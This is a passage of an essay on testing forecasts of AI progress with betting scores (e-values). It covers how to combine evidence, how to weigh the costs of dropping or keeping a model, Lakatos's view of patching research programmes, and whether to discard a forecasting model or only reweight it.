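Every bet against the model implies an alternative forecast. Putting half the stake on the top fifth of the model's forecast and half on the rest is the best long-run bet for a sceptic who thinks results will land in the top fifth half the time. If the stake starts at 1, it equals the Bayes factor for the sceptic's forecast over the model. The stake grows in the long run only if results land in the top fifth more than about 34% of the time. If they land there 30% of the time, the model is wrong but the stake still shrinks.

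Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that there are endless possible betting scores and asks for real examples in which the study's purpose justifies the choice. For a timeline model, the sceptic can justify the bet by showing that it targets the most damaging error. Greenland also asks for examples with uncertain sampling assumptions, and AI forecasting is one. The fifths must allow for measurement error. Otherwise, noise in METR's estimates could make a good model look too slow.

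A sceptic who worries about errors in both directions can bet half the stake that the forecasts are too slow and half that they are too fast. Four results in a row in the top fifth, or four in the bottom fifth, would then bring the total to 19.6, just short of the threshold. Five in a row would bring it to 49.

The sceptic can also base each bet on past results. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, suggest starting with equal bets on every range, then betting on each in proportion to one plus the number of results that have landed there. Five results in a row in any one fifth of the forecast turn a stake of 1 into about 25. This method can therefore also detect a forecast that is too wide, where every result lands near the middle.

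Each bet must leave some money on every range. A sceptic who puts everything on the top fifth has 625 after four successes, but a single failure leaves nothing for later bets.

These bets are against the model's overall forecast, so a large stake may mean that only the prior is wrong. To test the structure, the sceptic can play a separate game against each parameter value. The smallest stake among these games measures the evidence against the structure, as Ramdas and colleagues explain. If the stake against a doubling time of 3.6 months stays small while the stakes against 6, 7 and 8 months become huge, the forecaster should widen the prior.

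### Results that depend on each other

Multiplying the stakes is valid only if each bet is fair given everything known when the sceptic makes it. In the example, if the model is correct, the next result must have a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, whatever the earlier results were. The model can meet this condition even when results are related, as long as it updates its forecast after each one.

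Four benchmark scores from one new AI system would violate the condition. In the extreme case where a single cause puts all four in the same fifth, a correct model would produce a stake of 39 one time in five. The sceptic should average the four stakes instead, which gives 2.5. Ramdas and colleagues show that an average of e-values is an e-value however closely the results are related.

Overlapping forecasts cause a similar problem. A forecaster who predicts each quarter what the time horizon will be a year later makes three more forecasts before the first can be checked. Arnold and colleagues split such a series into separate games, one for each quarter of the year, and average them. To keep the chance of a false rejection at 5%, the average of the highest stakes reached in the four games must be at least 75 instead of 20. With the bet on fifths, that takes 19 top-fifth results in a row,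 or almost five years. Forecasting only the next quarter gives a much faster test.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied these methods to inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models mostly gave reliable probabilities, while one family of more complicated models was too confident. That family failed in distinct episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period sometimes missed such failures, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

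A timeline forecaster can use the path of the stake in the same way. A stake that jumps once and then stays level suggests a passing disturbance, and the forecaster may only need to change the model to allow for occasional jumps. A stake that keeps growing for several quarters suggests that the model has the wrong trend.

### What each mistake would cost

A threshold of 20 comes from the 5% convention and ignores what is at stake. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the sceptic's alternative is right and the model wrong, $C_{\text{keep}}$ the cost of keeping a bad model, and $C_{\text{drop}}$ the cost of dropping a good one. Dropping the model has the lower expected cost when

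$$M > \frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{keep}}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 10%. For someone preparing safeguards, keeping a model that is too slow might do three times as much harm as dropping a good one. The stake then has to pass 3, which takes two top-fifth results. If dropping a good model would do three times as much harm instead, perhaps because years of other work depend on it, the stake has to pass 27, which takes four top-fifth results in a row.

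*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives a rule for choosing among responses of different strength. The forecaster estimates the loss from each response if the model were right, and decides how large an average loss to accept in that case. The forecaster then takes the strongest response whose loss is no more than the stake multiplied by the acceptable average loss. In the table, the loss is 5 for needlessly widening the prior and 30 for needlessly discarding the model, and the acceptable average loss is 1.

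| Top-fifth results in a row | Stake | Strongest response allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Reweight |
| 2 | 6.3 | Widen |
| 3 | 15.6 | Widen |
| 4 | 39 | Discard |

If the model is right, the average loss from dropping it stays within the limit, even if the forecaster works out the possible losses only after seeing the results. The corresponding rule with tail probabilities doesn't guarantee this, and in Grünwald's example of increasingly drastic vaccination campaigns it produced an average loss 2.6 times the limit. Grünwald's own rule leaves out the loss from keeping a bad model, so a forecaster who fears that mistake more should accept a larger average loss from dropping a good one.

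Whether to discard a model also depends on what it is for. The biological anchors model gave poor dates, but it could still be used to rank the causes of earlier arrival. In the simplified calculation with the original inputs, reducing the required computation by a factor of ten brings the date forward by 1.8 years, and doubling the yearly gain from algorithms brings it forward by 7.6 years. With the corrected inputs, the figures are 1.0 and 2.6 years. Correcting the inputs changes the date by a decade, but faster algorithmic progress matters more in both versions. The ranking is reliable only if the model's error does not affect one cause much more than the other.

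### Rescuing a model with patches

Discarding a model after every failure would also be a mistake. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of further assumptions. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters adjust the belt. If a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws imply, astronomers look for another body pulling on it before they give up the laws.

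Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme degenerates if its new versions only explain failures after the event or keep making false predictions. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters explained why the first socialist revolution took place in backward Russia but had not predicted that it would.

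Frequent revision is therefore not a fault in itself. The AI Futures team moved its dates later and then earlier within about three months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. By Lakatos's standard, each new version should correctly predict something that the old version and its rivals did not. The August 2026 version predicted METR's November estimate somewhat poorly.

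A team could avoid rejection forever by patching its model whenever the sceptic's stake approaches 20, if each new version reset the stake to 1. The sceptic can prevent this by betting against the team instead of the model. In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides on a whim each day what to forecast, and the sceptic's winnings carry over from day to day whatever method the forecaster uses. If four successive versions of a timeline model each produce one result in the top fifth, no single version has failed badly, but the stake against the team is 39.

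### Testing the successor

A new model built to explain the results that contradicted the old one will fit them, so those results can't test it. Shafer's betting approach requires the sceptic to declare each bet before the outcome is known. He also points out that a scientist who makes twenty all-or-nothing bets of a dollar each, loses the first nineteen and collects 20 dollars on the last has only broken even. Similarly, someone who tries twenty replacement models and announces the one that predicted well should report the stakes on all twenty.

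Timeline forecasters have too few results to reserve many for testing, but they can withhold the results for one company's systems or one benchmark from the people building a replacement model, then test the model on them. Results that arrive after the model is published make a better test, because nobody can have fitted the model to them, even by accident.

For the old model, *Comment* (2008), a short reply to a paper on checking hierarchical models, also recommends fixing the checks in advance. A forecaster could publish the conditions for discarding a timeline model along with the model:

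- the quantity, the set of tasks, and what to do if the tasks change
- the forecast for each date, divided into fifths that allow for measurement error
- the bets, or the rule for choosing them
- the stakes at which the forecaster will widen the priors and stop using the model for dates

The choice of tasks can determine whether the stake grows or shrinks. The top fifth of Cotra's January 2026 forecast began at about 40 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours on the new tasks is below that threshold and would shrink the stake to 0.625, while the 68 hours implied by its February estimate is above it and would raise the stake to 2.5.

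### The case for never discarding

Some forecasters would never discard a model, only reduce its weight. A model with zero weight can't recover, and Lakatos argued that degenerating research programmes sometimes do. Using weights also avoids an arbitrary threshold for discarding a model, and a model's weight falls automatically when a rival predicts better.

Reweighting works well if a rival model on the list did predict better. Suppose the old model has a weight of 90% and a faster model has 10%. The faster model gives a 50% chance to the top fifth of the old model's forecast range, and divides the rest in the same proportions as the old model. After four results in the top fifth, the old model's weight falls to 19%. If the next five results all land below the top fifth, it recovers to 71%. A forecaster who had discarded the old model after the first four results would have missed this recovery.

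Reweighting fails when every model on the list is wrong in the same way, because the weights only compare the models with each other. Suppose two models have weights of 90% and 10%, and both give a 20% chance to a result in the top fifth. Four such results would leave the weights unchanged, although a sceptic betting against either model would have turned 1 into 39. A reserve for unlisted models, split into faster and slower parts, could take some of the weight, but neither part would identify the mechanism the listed models lack.

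Keeping a failed model at a low weight does little harm, so it makes sense to retain several such models and keep scoring them. But if all of them fail together, the forecaster should stop using their dates, whatever their relative weights, even before a replacement is ready.
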